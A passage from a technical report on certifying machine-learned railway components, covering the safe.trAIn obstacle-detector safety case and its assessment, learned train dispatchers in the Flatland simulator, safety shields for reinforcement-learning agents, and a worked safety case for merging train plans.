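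The fusion program has to balance missed obstacles against false alarms. Suppose the camera and lidar each miss 5% of people, independently. If the train brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses only 0.25% of people but reacts to every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both do, it reacts to fewer false alarms but misses almost 10% of people. The project's design combined the two rules.

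The safety target came from a risk analysis with event trees, which trace how a missed obstacle could lead to an accident. Because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, the project set a limit per obstacle instead of per hour:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall ≤ 1%.

Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. A detector that finds 197 out of 200 has a recall of 98.5% and fails the target because it misses more than the permitted 1%. Meller and colleagues equate the 1% limit with SIL 2. The limit also matches the error probability for human drivers given in a 1993 German study.

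The target is modest enough to test. By the statistical rule used earlier for failure rates, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. A single train would take at least 300 years to have that many encounters in service, but engineers can stage them on a test site. The staged encounters must also resemble those on a real line, so 300 approaches to the same dummy in the same weather would not be enough.

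### What the exercise covered

The partners planned only a partial safety case. They built a prototype and wrote enough of the case to show how the argument would work, focusing on the parts specific to machine learning. Test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange, so they relied mainly on a virtual test field, software that feeds recorded and computer-generated scenes to the detector. Siemens Mobility recorded the real scenes at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars.

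The test data arrived late. The partners extended the project by three months, and the assessors received the final safety case only near the end. Röhrig, who wrote TÜV Rheinland's report, notes that limited resources and data may explain some of the weak arguments. The result is therefore better evidence about the method than about how good a learned detector could become.

### From 22 concerns to evidence

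The core of the safety case was a list of AI safety concerns. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) defines these as underlying problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. The project identified 22 such concerns. The developers break each concern into concrete goals, turn each goal into a requirement with a yes-or-no answer, and assign the necessary evidence to a phase of development.

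Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate this on the network that finds the track. The network learns from images in which people have marked the track, so one concern is wrong labels. If one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the network learns from contradictory examples. The requirements include testing each labeller's knowledge of the guidelines and manually checking a fixed percentage of labels. Developers must also train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately altered ones, and test both versions on accurately labelled images. The difference in performance must stay below a limit.

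The performance score is the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the score is 900 / 1,100 ≈ 0.82.

For robustness, developers alter real images to imitate conditions such as poor light, bad weather or dirt on the lens. If *Dᵢ* is the set of images for condition *i*, the requirement is

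score(*Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every condition *i*,

where *vᵢ* is a minimum that depends on how likely and how dangerous the condition is. Since the list of conditions may be incomplete, the developers must also search for weaknesses that nobody expected.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that methods exist for 17 of the 22 concerns. The table gives examples.

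| Phase | Concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Inadequate description of operating conditions | A controlled process for writing and maintaining the description |
| Data preparation | Wrong labels, bias, unrepresentative data | Data quality measures, partly with expert review |
| Training | Poor fit, lack of robustness, lack of explainability | Training curves, robustness tests, analysis of what influences the network |
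| System tests | Computer too slow for the network | Tests on the actual hardware |
| System tests | Problems with data from real operation | Test tracks, or "shadow mode", in which the detector runs on an ordinary train without controlling it |

Whether a detector passes a yes-or-no requirement depends on where the limit is set. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no general rule exists for choosing these limits, so a team of safety, AI and railway experts has to set them. They also acknowledge that resolving the concerns does not yield a probability of harm. A developer could satisfy every requirement on the list and still have a detector that misses 5% of people, so the 1% target needs separate evidence.

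### The concerns that remained open

Zeller and Schnitzer list four concerns that the project could not show it had resolved. The examples in the table are invented.

| Concern | Example | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | The detector finds computer-generated people more easily than real ones | Proof that results on synthetic images also hold for real ones |
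| Rare cases | A person lies between the rails under a grey blanket | A way to identify such cases, and a reliable warning when a scene is unlike the training data |
| Uncertainty | In fog, the detector reports high confidence in a wrong answer | Evidence that development had reduced each kind of uncertainty, and a reliable monitor for operation |
| Data drift | A new type of noise barrier changes the background along the line | A monitor that detects the change during operation |

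The concerns differ in how hard they are to resolve. Methods for detecting data drift already exist, but the project did not apply them to the detector. It did not address the concern about uncertainty either, although Meller and colleagues describe an architecture that passes uncertainty estimates from the sensors to the fusion program.

The gap between synthetic and real data is a more fundamental problem. Schnitzer and colleagues propose requiring that the network's average score and the activity of its artificial neurons be similar on real and synthetic images. But developers use synthetic images mainly for scenes they cannot record, such as accidents, so they can check the match for ordinary scenes without knowing whether it holds for dangerous ones.

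The project dismissed the last of the 22 concerns, concept drift, as irrelevant. Unlike data drift, which is a change in the inputs, concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same input. Zeller and Schnitzer argue that people's appearance will not change significantly during the life of a train, so a person on the track will remain recognisable as one.

### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland found that EN 50126, EN 50129 and the European common safety method still apply to the functions of the whole train, even when some components are learned. This is plausible because a collision with a person is the same hazard whether a driver or a neural network overlooks them. Providing evidence for the learned component is harder. In a shorter summary, Röhrig adds that the standards have to be extended or interpreted for the particular case. There is no ready-made set of measures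 for achieving a given SIL, as he had also found for EN 50716.

The technical safety report, the engineering part of a safety case, normally argues first that the system works correctly without faults and then that it stays safe when faults occur. A learned detector can miss a person even when all its hardware is working, and Röhrig says that developers can find such errors only through tests. Developers may also be unable to correct these errors. If they retrain the detector to recognise people in dark coats, for example, it may start to miss people who are crouching.

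The project therefore added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report, for dangerous errors that tests had revealed but developers could not remove without side effects. This is a major departure from conventional practice, in which a supplier who knows what triggers a software fault is expected to correct it. The supplier of a learned detector would instead have to argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. Röhrig doubts that test results can support such an argument yet, because the tests were limited and nobody knew how well they represented real operation.

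His other criticisms concern specific parts of the case:

- **Limits.** The reasons for choosing particular acceptance criteria and limits were not convincing.
- **Heat maps.** These images highlight the areas that most influenced the network. Meller and colleagues give them a decisive role in the safety argument, but Röhrig found that their meaning depends heavily on who interprets them.
- **Different detection paths.** Meller and colleagues describe a combination of learned and conventional detectors as a central principle of the architecture. According to Röhrig, the project considered this but did not actually put it into practice.
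- **Fusion.** It was unclear whether the combined system performed better than its individual components.

The criticism of the detection paths matters most for the safety argument. A conventional detector could catch some of the network's errors, but without a working example the assessors could not judge how many.

TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reaches similar conclusions. The detector did not meet its functional requirements, especially the required range of 600 metres. The procedure for development, testing and the safety case seemed suitable in principle, but its results were less mature than those for programmed software. The project also had not examined whether the training tools were fit for safety work. TÜV NORD Systems considers such an examination more important than in conventional development, partly because errors in a training tool are harder to discover.

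Meller and colleagues give a milder account. They report that the assessors found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype, and that realistic tests had validated the technical concepts. They do not mention Röhrig's finding that the detector did not perform well enough for its intended use. The two accounts agree about the method, but someone who read only the developer's report would think the evidence was more favourable than it is.

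### When expert judgement replaces conformity

TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both found that assessing a learned system involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement. The assessor has to decide whether a particular argument is good enough for its intended use, rather than compare the developer's methods with a table in the standard.

The change makes independence harder to maintain. Neither the supplier nor the assessor chooses the criteria when a standards committee has written them, but if no committee has, someone on the project must propose them, and assessors are among the few people who know enough to do so. TÜV Rheinland led the part of safe.trAIn that set the requirements for the safety case, contributed to the architecture and the safety concept, and then helped assess the result. It had also been a partner in an earlier study, led by Siemens Mobility, whose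 findings supported the choice of SIL 2.

Having the assessor on the project team was reasonable in a research project that aimed to develop a method, but EN 50129 would not allow it in a real approval. An assessor who has helped choose a limit may also find it hard to conclude later that the limit was too low.

The assessment also becomes less repeatable. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 in clear weather and 0.84 in fog. One assessor accepts a minimum of 0.80 for fog and approves it, while another requires 0.85 and rejects it, even though both have applied the method correctly. A railway in another country would then have less reason to accept the first assessor's verdict without repeating the work, which would weaken cross-acceptance.

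The similar findings of TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD are only weak evidence that assessors would agree, because both worked on the same project and produced a joint assessment of the safety case concept. A better test would be to give the same evidence to two assessors who do not know each other's conclusions. Setting every limit before the tests begin, as Schnitzer and colleagues' method requires, would also prevent anyone from adjusting the limits to fit the results.

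Assessors also need broader competence, because they have to understand railway operation and judge whether a sample is representative, whether synthetic images are realistic enough and whether a heat map is meaningful. Few individuals can do all of this, so a team like the one that sets the limits would be more suitable. But expertise alone is not enough. The assessor of the Cambrian signalling recognised that important evidence was missing and then accepted a weak substitute. Assessors will face that kind of decision more often as approvals depend more on judgement.

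### AutomatedTrain and the limits of its assessment

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42.6 million in federal funding. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* describes two test vehicles. One, a Siemens Mireo train, drove itself at up to 40 km/h between a siding and a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre. It monitored for obstacles and could brake for them. The other, a Stuttgart suburban train, carried Bosch's obstacle detector in shadow mode on its normal network.

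TÜV SÜD, the independent safety assessor, assessed only the system architecture and requirements, under phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126, which run from the initial concept to the architecture and end before detailed design. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports tests of the complete system on the Mireo but no independent assessment of a trained detector or its error rate. The project therefore supports TÜV Rheinland's view that the existing standards work at system level, but it does not resolve the problems that the assessors found inside the learned component in safe.trAIn.

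### From obstacles to train plans

Much of the method would also suit learned agents that propose train plans. Their developers could use a similar list of concerns, and would need the same evidence about training tools and an equivalent of Section 2½ for known errors they cannot remove. They would also have to describe the operating conditions for which the agents are suitable, such as track layout, types of train and density of traffic. Work on such descriptions has already begun for driverless trains. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) announced two new standards from safe.trAIn, one that defines terms and one that explains how to specify operating conditions on the railway.

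In the project's development process, software repeats the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case whenever the model or its data change. This could save a lot of work for developers who retrain their agents every month, but Zeller and Schnitzer note that software cannot produce evidence such as design reviews and that experts still have to interpret some of the measurements. An assessor would also have to decide whether the new results are good enough.

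The 1% target does not transfer to plan merging, because it is based on a train that meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. A merge step that runs every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If 1% of its merged plans were dangerous, a single control area would receive almost three dangerous plans every day. A planner needs a limit per hour, or a much lower limit per decision.

Recall is also of little use for judging passing orders. People can label an image because a person is either on the track or not, but a traffic situation may have several good passing orders and no single correct label.

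Recorded tests are also less useful for a planner than for a detector. A video of a person on the track remains a valid test for the next version of a detector, because the person was there whatever the detector reported. But a planner's decisions affect where the trains will be five minutes later, so traffic recorded under one version may never occur under the next. Developers therefore have to repeat the simulation with each new version in control.

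Schnitzer and colleagues excluded concept drift and deliberately manipulated images, and both exclusions would be difficult to justify for a planner. Concept drift is a concern because a new timetable or priority rule can change the right decision for the same train positions. Manipulated images were left out because such attacks were very unlikely according to the risk analysis. Agents that exchange plans by radio, some of them owned by competing companies, would need a new analysis of that risk.

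A planner, on the other hand, works with positions, times and routes, which a simulator can represent exactly, so it does not need realistic images. The simulation differs from reality in what it leaves out, such as a temporary weight limit or the way drivers respond to a delay.

A planner's developers can base its safety case on an ordinary program that checks each finished plan, rather than on the planner's own performance, provided that the program has the correct data and can block every dangerous plan. This option was not available for the obstacle detector, because no conventional program can recognise obstacles well enough to take over from the neural network. The network's own performance therefore has to be part of the safety argument.

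## Learned train dispatchers and the checkers built around them

Researchers have trained agents to dispatch as many as 80 trains in simulation, but without a safety argument that a railway could use. Other research has produced checkers for learned agents. A checker is a small, separately assured component that accepts or rejects what an untrusted planner proposes. Some checkers come with mathematical proofs, so they could support a safety case even if nobody can explain how the agents decide.

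### A simulator in which trains cannot collide

*Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple railway simulator for training and comparing such agents. The Swiss Federal Railways, which run more than 10,000 trains a day, already had a detailed physical simulator, but it was too complex for quick experiments. Flatland represents the railway as a grid of square cells, each of which records only the ways a train may pass through it.

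A train occupies one cell and faces north, east, south or west. At each time step, it can go forward, turn left, turn right, halt, or continue as before. It never has more than two directions to choose from, and between junctions it has only one.

Before the Flatland simulator moves a train, it checks that the next cell will be free, and it makes the train wait if another train is in the way. Flatland therefore contains the equivalent of an interlocking that never fails. Newer versions can penalise agents when trains "crash", but according to the Flatland Association's *Environment* page, this means the simulator had to force a train to stop. Bad decisions lead to delay or deadlock, in which a train cannot move for the rest of the simulation. A typical example is two trains meeting head-on on a single track.

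In early tests by Mohanty and colleagues, with five trains on a 25 × 25 grid, most of the learned methods brought 71% to 86% of trains to their destinations, while a conventional planning program brought all of them. Conventional methods also dominated the public competition.

### A dispatcher that learns when trains should depart

AI4REALNET, a European project on artificial intelligence for power grids, railways and air traffic, produced a stronger learned dispatcher in May 2026. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the earlier difficulty to how agents learned when to depart. A train departs only once but makes many decisions along its route, so agents got little practice with departures, even though a single badly timed one can block a junction.

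The system uses separate neural networks for dispatching and routing. The dispatching network decides whether a waiting train should depart, based on how full the railway is, how much time remains, and where the train's two shortest routes overlap with those of trains already running. After departure, the routing network decides whether the train should keep to its planned route, take another, or stop. Each train has its own copy of both networks and observes only part of the railway, including some of what the next train on its route observes. The trains do not negotiate a common plan, so the system has no merge step.

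The networks learned to copy the decisions of a search program that tried many possible continuations of each traffic situation. The networks then guided the next round of searches, which produced better examples to learn from. Castagna and colleagues discarded examples from trains that failed to arrive. They trained the routing network first and stopped once more than half of 15 trains reached their destinations on a test map, because further training brought little improvement.

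They compared the system with four other methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Each train takes the action that brings it closest to its destination |
| Prioritised planning | A program plans conflict-free paths for one train after another; part of the winning entry in the 2020 competition |
| Deadlock avoidance | Trains keep to fixed paths, and a rule holds them back to prevent deadlock |
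| TreeLSTM | An earlier learned system with a single network for departures and routes |

The tests included 50 simulations at each of five levels of difficulty, from 7 trains to 80. With 7 or 10 trains, every method except the greedy one performed about equally well, and prioritised planning brought the most trains to their destinations. The new system did best in heavier traffic. With 80 trains, about half arrived and no more than four (5%) were in deadlock on average. The others had not departed or were still travelling when the simulation ended. Castagna and colleagues report almost twice as many arrivals as with earlier methods.

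That comparison probably favours the new system. Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with 46 at mixed speeds. Prioritised planning and TreeLSTM were designed and tested with mixed speeds, and both did much worse in the denser traffic. The harder levels also tested congestion more than breakdowns, because the probability of a breakdown fell from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80.

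Castagna and colleagues also replaced each network in turn with a greedy rule. With greedy departures, the system matched the full version for up to 10 trains, but deadlocks became common in heavier traffic. With greedy routes, deadlocks were less frequent than under the fully greedy method because the dispatching network held trains back. The low deadlock rate with 80 trains therefore depends partly on keeping many of them off the railway.

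### What the dispatching tests leave out

Castagna and colleagues state that they did not consider safety. They also assumed perfect communication and excluded hostile messages, staff shortages and a lack of rolling stock. Trains in their simulations, unlike real ones, can stop within one time step. Since the versions used in the study, Flatland has added acceleration and braking, intermediate stops, and bridges where one track crosses another.

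Flatland's cells also don't include weight limits or overhead wires. The Flatland results, like those from the Italian line, measure how well traffic flows, not how often a plan would create a hazard.

AI4REALNET plans a broader evaluation than this one study. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for October 2024 to September 2025, describes 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, with simulated cyberattacks and failures. The project also covers several ways of dividing work between people and machines, from full human control to full automation, but its tests still take place in simulation.

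### How a shield works

A shield is a checker that also replaces a rejected action with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Penalizing dangerous actions makes them less likely but does not rule them out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an agent without a shield learned to score reasonably well but broke the safety rule throughout training.

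Engineers build a shield in four steps. An invented train that has to stop before the end of its movement authority illustrates them.

Engineers write a model of how the train and its surroundings can behave. In this example, the train has a speed from 0 to 3. At each time step, it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one, or keeps it the same, then moves as many cells as its new speed.

**The safety property.** The train must never pass the end of its authority.

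**The safe region.** Software calculates from which states the train can always stay safe. It starts with *W*₀, the set of all states in which the train has not passed the end, and repeatedly removes states from which it could no longer avoid doing so:

*Wₖ*₊₁ = the states in *Wₖ* where at least one action keeps the train in *Wₖ*, whatever the surroundings do.

The calculation ends when a round removes nothing. The table gives the shortest remaining distance, in cells, that the software accepts at each speed.

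| Speed | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A train at speed 3 with two cells left has not broken the rule yet. If it brakes, it moves two cells, reaches the end at speed 2, and must pass it in the next step, so the second round removes this state. A third round changes nothing, so the last column describes the safe region.

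The shield permits only actions that keep the train in the safe region. With five cells left and a speed of 2, the train may brake or keep its speed. Accelerating would leave it two cells at speed 3, one fewer than it needs to stop. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

On-board train protection already applies a similar braking calculation. A shield extends the method to any property that engineers can express in logic and calculate from a finite model. Every step the shield permits keeps the system in the safe region, just as every step an interlocking permits preserves the property that SafeCap proves.

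The guarantee does not depend on how the agent works. The shield permits only safe actions, even if the agent has a million weights that nobody can trace or chooses at random. Developers can also retrain the agent without repeating the proof, as long as the model, the property and the shield stay the same. This removes much of the difficulty that EN 50716 creates for learned software, but the railway must show that the shield and its model are correct.

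### When the model is wrong

According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the model must be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real surroundings might do. The model in the example above leaves out slippery rails, and the shield would permit a train to be at speed 3 with three cells left. If braking then has no effect for one step, the train will reach the end still at speed 3 and overrun it.

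Engineers could add failed braking to the model, but if they allow any number of failures in a row, the only safe speed is 0 and the shield would never let the train start. A useful model must include the probability of failure, which engineers usually have to estimate.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shield based on a single estimate for each probability can violate its safety requirement. They instead use a range for each probability that contains the true value with a chosen confidence, and the shield limits the risk even for the worst value in the range.

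If engineers record 1,000 brake applications without a failure, for example, their best single estimate of the failure probability is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would allow no margin. By the usual statistical rule, the true probability could be as high as about 0.3%, and a shield based on this upper limit would keep a longer distance. As the engineers collect more data, the range of plausible probabilities narrows and the shield can permit more actions.

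This method changes the guarantee from "never" to "with at most a given probability", and that guarantee holds only with a certain confidence. It also requires data from the conditions in which the trains will run. Data from a thousand brake applications in summer does not show how trains will brake in autumn, when fallen leaves make rails slippery.

### Why one shield for all trains becomes too large

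A central shield has to consider every combination of train positions. If each train can be on any of 100 track sections, two trains have 10,000 combinations and 40 trains have 10⁸⁰, even without counting speeds or signals. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their small grid maps. When they divided the map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells, each with its own shield, the method worked with four agents.

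A shield for each agent can also keep the calculation small, but an agent can rarely guarantee safety alone. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the example of a line of cars. A car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. After such a collision, the car that was hit stops and can no longer control the gap ahead.

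Brorholt and colleagues solve this with a chain of assumptions. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it will not hit the next car. That car's shield relies on this guarantee and provides a similar one to the car ahead, and so on. Each shield needs only the speeds of two cars and the distance between them. In two case studies, the method reduced the calculation time from hours to seconds, and the agents did not have to communicate while running.

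Trains that follow one another form a similar chain. Two trains at opposite ends of a single-track section do not, because each can safely enter only if the other waits. If each shield has to allow for anything the other train might do, it must forbid its own train to enter, and neither train ever moves.

### Contracts that depend on each other

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, address this problem. Each agent receives a local obligation, such as "train 2 waits until train 1 has left the section". The complete set of obligations is a contract. If φ₁ to φₙ are the agents' obligations and Φ is the safety property for the whole system, the contract must satisfy

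φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ → Φ.

The whole system is therefore safe if every agent keeps its obligation. Each shield may assume that the other agents keep theirs. This reasoning could become circular, with train 1 safe only because train 2 keeps its obligation, and vice versa. Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking all the obligations together before the agents start. Their software looks for a region of states in which each agent has a list of permitted actions, and any combination of choices from those lists leads to a state in the region.

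Under the contract above, train 1 may enter or wait, and train 2 must wait. Both combinations are safe, so the trains can choose without contacting each other. The trains on the Italian line instead agree on specific plans during operation, and the merge step still has to check the result.

Adalat and colleagues prove that every run satisfies the safety property if these conditions hold:

- The model has a finite number of states and reproduces exactly the behaviour that matters for safety.
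- The agents start in a state that the check has covered.
- Each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes and the contract in force.
- Every agent always obeys its shield.
- The agents change to another contract only between runs, when the simulation resets.

The last two would be difficult on a railway because trains do not return to their starting positions when engineers want to change a contract. To change one during operation, engineers would have to prove that every train's current state is safe under the new contract, much as they would for a handover between signalling computers.

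Because every train must obey, each train's safety depends on equipment in other trains, which competitors may own. If any one of 40 shields could cause the hazard in the earlier interlocking example, the target of 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow each shield a rate of only about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the band for SIL 4, the strictest level. The railway would therefore still need an interlocking or some other independent protection.

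### What the contract experiments found

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts in six simulated tasks, including Flatland, a warehouse and a line of cars. In three of them, independent shields for the full safety property did not exist, because each would have had to account for anything the other agents might do. In the other three, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary independent shields and nearly matched a centrally controlled system with a shield.

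The Flatland test had two trains on a 7 × 3 grid, ran for 12 time steps and excluded breakdowns. The software examined 4,097 possible contracts and certified 337. During training, a selection program tried only certified contracts, so its choices could not make the system unsafe. It favoured the contracts that had recently produced the best results.

The other tests were also small, with two or three learned agents. Contracts remove the central controller during operation, but the advance check still covers the complete model and every agent's obligation together, so it faces much the same growth in combinations as a central shield. The method of Brorholt and colleagues avoids this by using a small part of the model for each agent, but it only works if the agents depend on each other in a fixed order. A busy station would need a method that handles mutual dependence among many trains.

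### Safe trains may never arrive

A shield guarantees the property engineers specified if the model and inputs are correct. If that property is "no collision", trains that never move satisfy it, as do two trains stuck facing each other on a single track.

The property a shield enforces can include freedom from deadlock. In the Flatland test by Adalat and colleagues, shields prevented either train from entering a position from which it could never move again. This does not guarantee that a train arrives, because a train that could leave but always waits is not in deadlock.

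The reason is that these shields use safety properties. A safety property fails at a definite moment, such as when two trains enter the same section, so a shield can block the action that leads there. The property "the train eventually arrives" has no such moment, because the train might still arrive later. The logic that Adalat and colleagues use includes a "weak until" operator, under which train 2 fulfils an obligation to wait until train 1 has left the section even if train 1 never leaves.

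A deadline would make progress easier to check, because a requirement such as "the train arrives within 60 minutes" fails at a definite moment. However, no shield can guarantee that the train meets the deadline if a breakdown can last longer than 60 minutes. Railways therefore need to test separately whether trains keep moving, as Castagna and colleagues did with their arrival rates.

A shield also does not protect against hazards outside its model, such as a weight limit that engineers left out, even though its proof is correct.

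### Two safeguards in a shunting yard

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when a shield's inputs are wrong. The researchers simulated a train driving itself through a small shunting yard, using a case study from Hitachi. A neural network looked for signals in images from videos of the real track, while a formal model represented the controller, the signals and the train's movements. Earlier work had mathematically verified the steering system on the assumption that the detector made no mistakes.

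The researchers added two safeguards:

- **The safety shield** used a map of the yard. It ignored signals detected where none existed and stopped the train if the detector found nothing where a signal should be.
- **The certificate checker** examined each detected signal with conventional image processing, for example by looking for the expected outlines. It rejected the detection if it could not confirm these features.

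They ran 500 simulations for each combination, including a version in which the checker did not examine stop signals. A run ended when the train reached a stop signal, finished its route or got into a dangerous situation.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in model units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | All except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
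| No | All signals | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | All signals | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without either safeguard, the detector soon reported a stop signal that did not exist, and the train stopped. The train was completely safe, but only because it hardly moved, so Gruteser and colleagues measured the distance it travelled. Either safeguard removed these false alarms, so the train could travel far enough to meet real signals and make dangerous mistakes.

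The two safeguards together did much worse than the shield alone. The checker rejected every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, so the number of correct detections that reached the controller fell from 9,155 to 2,094.

Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by examining individual runs. The detector correctly recognised a signal that allowed the train to proceed, which satisfied the shield's requirement for a signal at that position. When the signal then changed to stop, the detector recognised the change, but the checker wrongly rejected the detection. The train therefore kept its earlier permission and passed the stop signal.

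When the checker left stop signals alone, the share of safe runs rose from 63.0% to 80.4%, which supports this explanation. With 500 runs per combination, the remaining difference from 82.8% could be chance. A checker can safely reject a permission, but when it rejects a stop signal, an older permission may remain in force. The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line had a similar effect.

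The same problem could affect a merge step that keeps the current plan whenever a checker rejects a new one. If the new plan holds a freight train back from a weakened bridge but contains an overlap elsewhere, rejecting the whole plan restores the danger at the bridge.

The percentages do not predict how often a real train would pass a stop signal, because the researchers selected images at random to match the model's state instead of simulating continuous journeys. The researchers also acknowledge that their detector was imperfect and that knowing the signal positions did not give enough protection. The comparison between combinations is more useful because each was tested with the same detector and model.

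### Still no certified system

None of these dispatchers or checkers is a certified railway system, and all the experiments took place in simulation. Gruteser and colleagues say their error rates would have to fall to the levels certification requires, and the AI4REALNET report mentions no certification. This is consistent with what Lefebvre Renard and colleagues found across the industry.

A shield would be easier to certify than the agents behind it, because engineers can state what it must do and test every output against that. It resembles the safety bag in EN 50716. The software that calculates the shield also needs evidence, since an error there could put a dangerous action on the permitted list. Under EN 50716, this software would belong to the strictest class of development tool, like the software that trains a neural network. But its output is easier to verify, because a second,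 simpler program can check that every permitted action in the finished safe region leads back into that region.

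## A safety case for the merge step, worked through

A checker can protect a railway from a bad planner only if engineers can specify which plans are dangerous. For the merge step, that work starts as EN 50126 does, with a definition of the system and a list of hazards. The safety case here is a constructed example. Except where a source is named, its hazards, figures and verdicts are inferences from the standards and experiments described earlier, and no assessor has reviewed them.

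### The system and its hazards

The example uses a control area like the Italian line, with up to 40 trains and a merge every five minutes, but learned agents produce each train's hypotheses instead of an optimiser. The merge step receives the selected hypotheses, the current plan, the positions of all trains, a map of the track and the restrictions in force. It produces one merged plan. The safety case covers the merge step but not the agents, their negotiation or the equipment that carries out the plan. Anything the merge step needs from these becomes an assumption, and the safety case must name someone who checks it.

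| Hazard | How a merged plan could cause it |
|---|---|
| Conflicting authority | Two trains receive permission for the same track section, or need the same points in different positions |
| Stale or incomplete state | The plan omits a train or a restriction, or uses positions from before a computer restarted |
| Unsuitable route | A heavy train crosses a weak bridge, or an electric train enters a line without overhead wires |
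| Train held in a dangerous place | A train waits in a tunnel that is filling with smoke, or stands across a level crossing |
| Deadlock | Trains block one another and none of them can move |

Incomplete state is, strictly speaking, a cause of the other hazards, but it belongs on the list because it needs its own remedy. The last two are easy to overlook because railways normally treat a stopped train as safe. Deadlock mostly causes delay, but passengers may climb down onto the track if their train stands for hours in summer heat, and staff may resort to manual commands that bypass some of the usual checks.

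### Design one: a separate protection system

In the first design, the merged plan authorises nothing. A separate system checks each movement before a train may begin it.

*Traffic CS System Concept* (Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues, 2025) describes a control architecture of this kind, which Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, is specifying. The traffic management system produces a precise timetable and a path for each train. A Plan Execution System turns these into timed requests to move points and to let trains proceed. It sends the requests to the European Trackside Protection System, which combines the work of today's interlocking and radio block centre. The Plan Execution System has only basic integrity, while the protection system has SIL 4.

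The protection system lets a train proceed only if no existing permission conflicts with the request and all necessary points are in position, including those that protect the path from the side. It moves points only if no train is standing on them and no permission includes them. It can refuse any request, and it continues to monitor the railway after granting one. If it can no longer confirm the position of points in a train's path, for example, it can send that train an emergency stop message.

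The merge step would belong in the traffic management system, which Golebniak, Kemkemer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traffic CS* as the only part of the architecture that detects and resolves conflicts between plans. Their reasons for separating planning from protection also apply to learned agents. Assessors can concentrate on the protection subsystem, it should change less often, and railways can improve their planning without always modifying the safety functions.

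The Plan Execution System repeats some of the protection system's checks before it sends a request, so that fewer requests fail. A railway could not count this as a second safety barrier, because both systems apply the same rules to the same map.

So far the architecture exists only as an unfinished specification. Europe's Rail's *Approving the Traffic CS System Concept as a direction for future specification* (2025) reports that eighteen experts approved the concept and two did not. It aims for specifications suitable for pilot installations by 2027. Europe's Rail's *Approving the Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions as an input for specification* (2026) based that work on more detailed design choices, but adoption by railways remains voluntary.

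The design choices appear in Europe's Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), a draft that mainly covers normal operation. One reviewer approved it only on condition that the safety of movements without fixed routes is demonstrated later. The draft also notes that Europe's national safety authorities have no common assessment criteria, so the authorities in Italy and Denmark might assess the same merge step differently.

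### What the protection system leaves to the planner

The architecture covers the five hazards unevenly.

| Hazard | What the protection system does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting authority | Refuses the request | Delay |
| Stale or incomplete state | Keeps its own record of trains, including those that have stopped communicating | A restriction missing from both systems |
| Unsuitable route | Enforces the restrictions it holds | A restriction that nobody entered, or that does not distinguish between types of train |
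| Train held in a dangerous place | The concept puts the check for no-stopping areas in the Plan Execution System | Most of the hazard |
| Deadlock | Keeps the trains apart | The deadlock itself |

A system that checks one request at a time can't easily catch deadlock. If two trains ask to enter a single-track line from opposite ends, each request may be safe because the trains would stop before they met, but granting both would leave them stuck.

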